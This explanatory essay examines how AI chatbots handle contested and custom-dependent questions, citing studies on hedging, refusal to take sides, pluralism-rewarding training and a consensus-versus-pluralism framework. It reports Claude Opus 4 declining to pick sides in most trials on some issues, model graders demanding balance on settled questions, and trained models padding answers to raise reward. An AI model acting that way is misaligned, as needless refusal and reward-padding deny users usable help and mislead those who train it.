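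An answer can get a high hedging score without being bland. The scale suits requests to argue one side, where opposing views weaken the argument. The daughter asked for advice, and an answer could get a 5 whether it explained four views in detail or had no content. Scoring coverage as well would separate the two, because the bland answer would score high on hedging and very low on coverage.

### A model that declined to take sides

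In 2025, some models avoided contested questions more openly. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to choose a side on issues from Britannica's ProCon website, which collects arguments on debates in the United States. Claude Opus 4 declined in 83% of trials on gun control and 74% on reparations for slavery. It declined more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues, but the other models almost never did.

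Claude stopped declining once the prompt included arguments, even equal numbers for and against. Balanced arguments give no extra reason to prefer a side, so Claude's earlier refusals can't have come from a firm judgement that the question was unsuitable. A chatbot that searches the web adds arguments to its own prompt all the time, so it may take a side it would otherwise have avoided.

Declining was also a reasonable response to a prompt that allowed only two positions. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, too. In Stray and colleagues' study, one participant complained that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had called a view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend", so the newer model doesn't always avoid taking sides.

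### What training rewards

Post-training may encourage blandness because it often combines many people's ratings into a single reward. The approval scores in Stray and colleagues' table show how this could happen. An answer that argued the conservative case averaged 0.61 across the two sides, while the balanced answer averaged about 0.69. A model trained on these averages would learn to stop taking sides, which may be what its developer wants. But a vague answer that everyone rated 0.65 would also score higher than the one-sided answer, and a model may learn to be vague more easily than it learns to summarize two positions fairly. Developers' rules on objectivity could have a similar effect if the people who rate the answers reward caution more than content.

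Evidence is mixed on whether training narrows answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) argues that training towards one consensus can push out minority views. But *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the apparent loss of diversity after such training came largely from models dropping irrelevant material and combining several answers into one longer answer. As a result, a user who asks only once might see more views than before.

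Fu and colleagues changed the reward so that it favours coverage directly. They start with a collection of everyday situations, each with at least five reference views. The model writes several answers to each situation, and software matches the views in an answer with the reference views, one to one, so that repeating a view earns nothing extra. The reward for each answer has three parts:

$$\text{reward} = w\,(5C + U) + F$$

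Coverage, $C$, is the share of reference views that the answer matches. Uniqueness, $U$, is the share of the answer's own views that are distinct. $F$ is a small bonus for the right layout, and $w$ is a fixed weight. Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The table compares the trained models with models that Fu and colleagues only prompted to give several views. One test scores the match with the reference views from 0 to 100. The other adapts Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark and uses a model as the judge.

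| Model | Match with reference views | Adapted Overton benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, asked for several views | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small models improved a lot on situations like those in their training, where they beat GPT-5.4. They improved less on the adapted benchmark and stayed slightly behind GPT-5.4 there. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning how the reference views are written. ChatGPT originally wrote those views and people checked them, so the training rewards agreement with a model's description of what people think.

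The reward for uniqueness mainly limited the length of answers. Without it, the model's answers kept growing during training, because extra text raised the chance of matching another view. So a model can replace a vague answer with a padded one, which would also give the daughter little she could use.

### Which questions deserve balance

A balanced answer is a mistake when the question is already settled. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose classifying each issue by scope and by nature. An issue is global if it would still make sense in a completely different country, and regional if it depends on local law, culture or history. Within that scope, it is a matter of consensus if a shared legal, scientific or moral standard settles it, and of pluralism if people's beliefs or interests can lead them to opposite conclusions.

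| | Consensus | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Protecting children's rights | Which political system is better |
| Regional | A law in force in one country | A country's debate about a welfare policy |

On a pluralism issue, a model should present the main perspectives, respect local sensitivities and not push one side. The father's care is such an issue, so the daughter should hear more than one view. On a consensus issue, the model should uphold the standard and not excuse violations of it. It therefore shouldn't give her a balanced answer if her brother proposes taking their father's pension without telling him.

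Models often apply balance where it doesn't belong. Chen and colleagues had native speakers of 14 languages use this framework to judge 4,750 question-answer pairs, then asked models to do the same. In Spanish, GPT-5.4 marked down answers on reproductive rights for lacking opposing views, although the annotators saw a consensus in Spanish law and public opinion. In Urdu, one question asked whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed an answer that rejected the idea because the answer left out conservative religious arguments. These examples come from the models' weakest combinations of language and topic, and the models were grading answers, not writing them. But a developer who used such grades as training rewards could make a model's answers blander.

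The framework is less useful when a request involves two countries, because each issue gets only one label. It also counts a law in force as a sign of regional consensus, even though governments often pass laws because people disagree. Under that rule, the woman whose sister is marrying another woman in Amsterdam could get an answer that treats her own country's ban as settled.

For the manager's note, the framework does give a clear result. Whether the schedule leaves time for testing is a question of fact, and only the wording is a matter of custom. The model can adapt the wording to Bangkok, but it has no reason to give a balanced answer about whether the testing time is missing.

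### Political opinion and custom

Most of the figures on balanced answers concern political opinion in the United States. Stray and colleagues tested only policy issues, and Triedman and Shmatikov found that refusals were most common on political issues. *Clash of Languages* covers many languages but not etiquette. Poole-Dayan and colleagues came closer to studying custom by including questions about family and religion, but all their participants lived in the United States, so their work can't show which views people in Bangkok would consider reasonable.

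The results should apply better to advice than to messages. An answer about the father's care can give one paragraph to the relatives' view and another to the friends', much like the balanced political answers. The manager's note can't have a blunt paragraph for Amsterdam and an indirect one for Bangkok, because both offices would read both. A colleague who loses face over the note will also blame the manager, whereas someone who dislikes a political answer can ignore the chatbot.

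### In defence of the bland answer

A bland answer carries little risk of offence, and it leaves the decision to the person who has to live with it. The chatbot has never met the father, and it talks to so many people that always recommending care homes could move thousands of families in the same direction. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes. Some messages, such as a holiday greeting to both offices, are better bland because nobody has to decide anything.

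An answer with several views, though, leaves the decision to the daughter just as fully and helps her make it. Asking what her father wants would do the same. A bland answer may also give little extra protection from offence, since few participants strongly disliked balanced political answers, even though these stated both sides' arguments openly.

A bland answer also favors some people over others. "Choose what feels right" treats the father's care as a matter of personal feeling, which her friends may accept but relatives who see it as a duty would not. If the answer doesn't help her decide, the current arrangement will probably continue, which suits whoever is comfortable with it, perhaps a brother who visits twice a year while she does the rest. The manager's bland note likewise best suits whoever wrote the schedule and would rather not reopen it. It does little for the colleagues in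 Bangkok, whose etiquette calls for tact about the missing testing time but doesn't require the manager to hide it.
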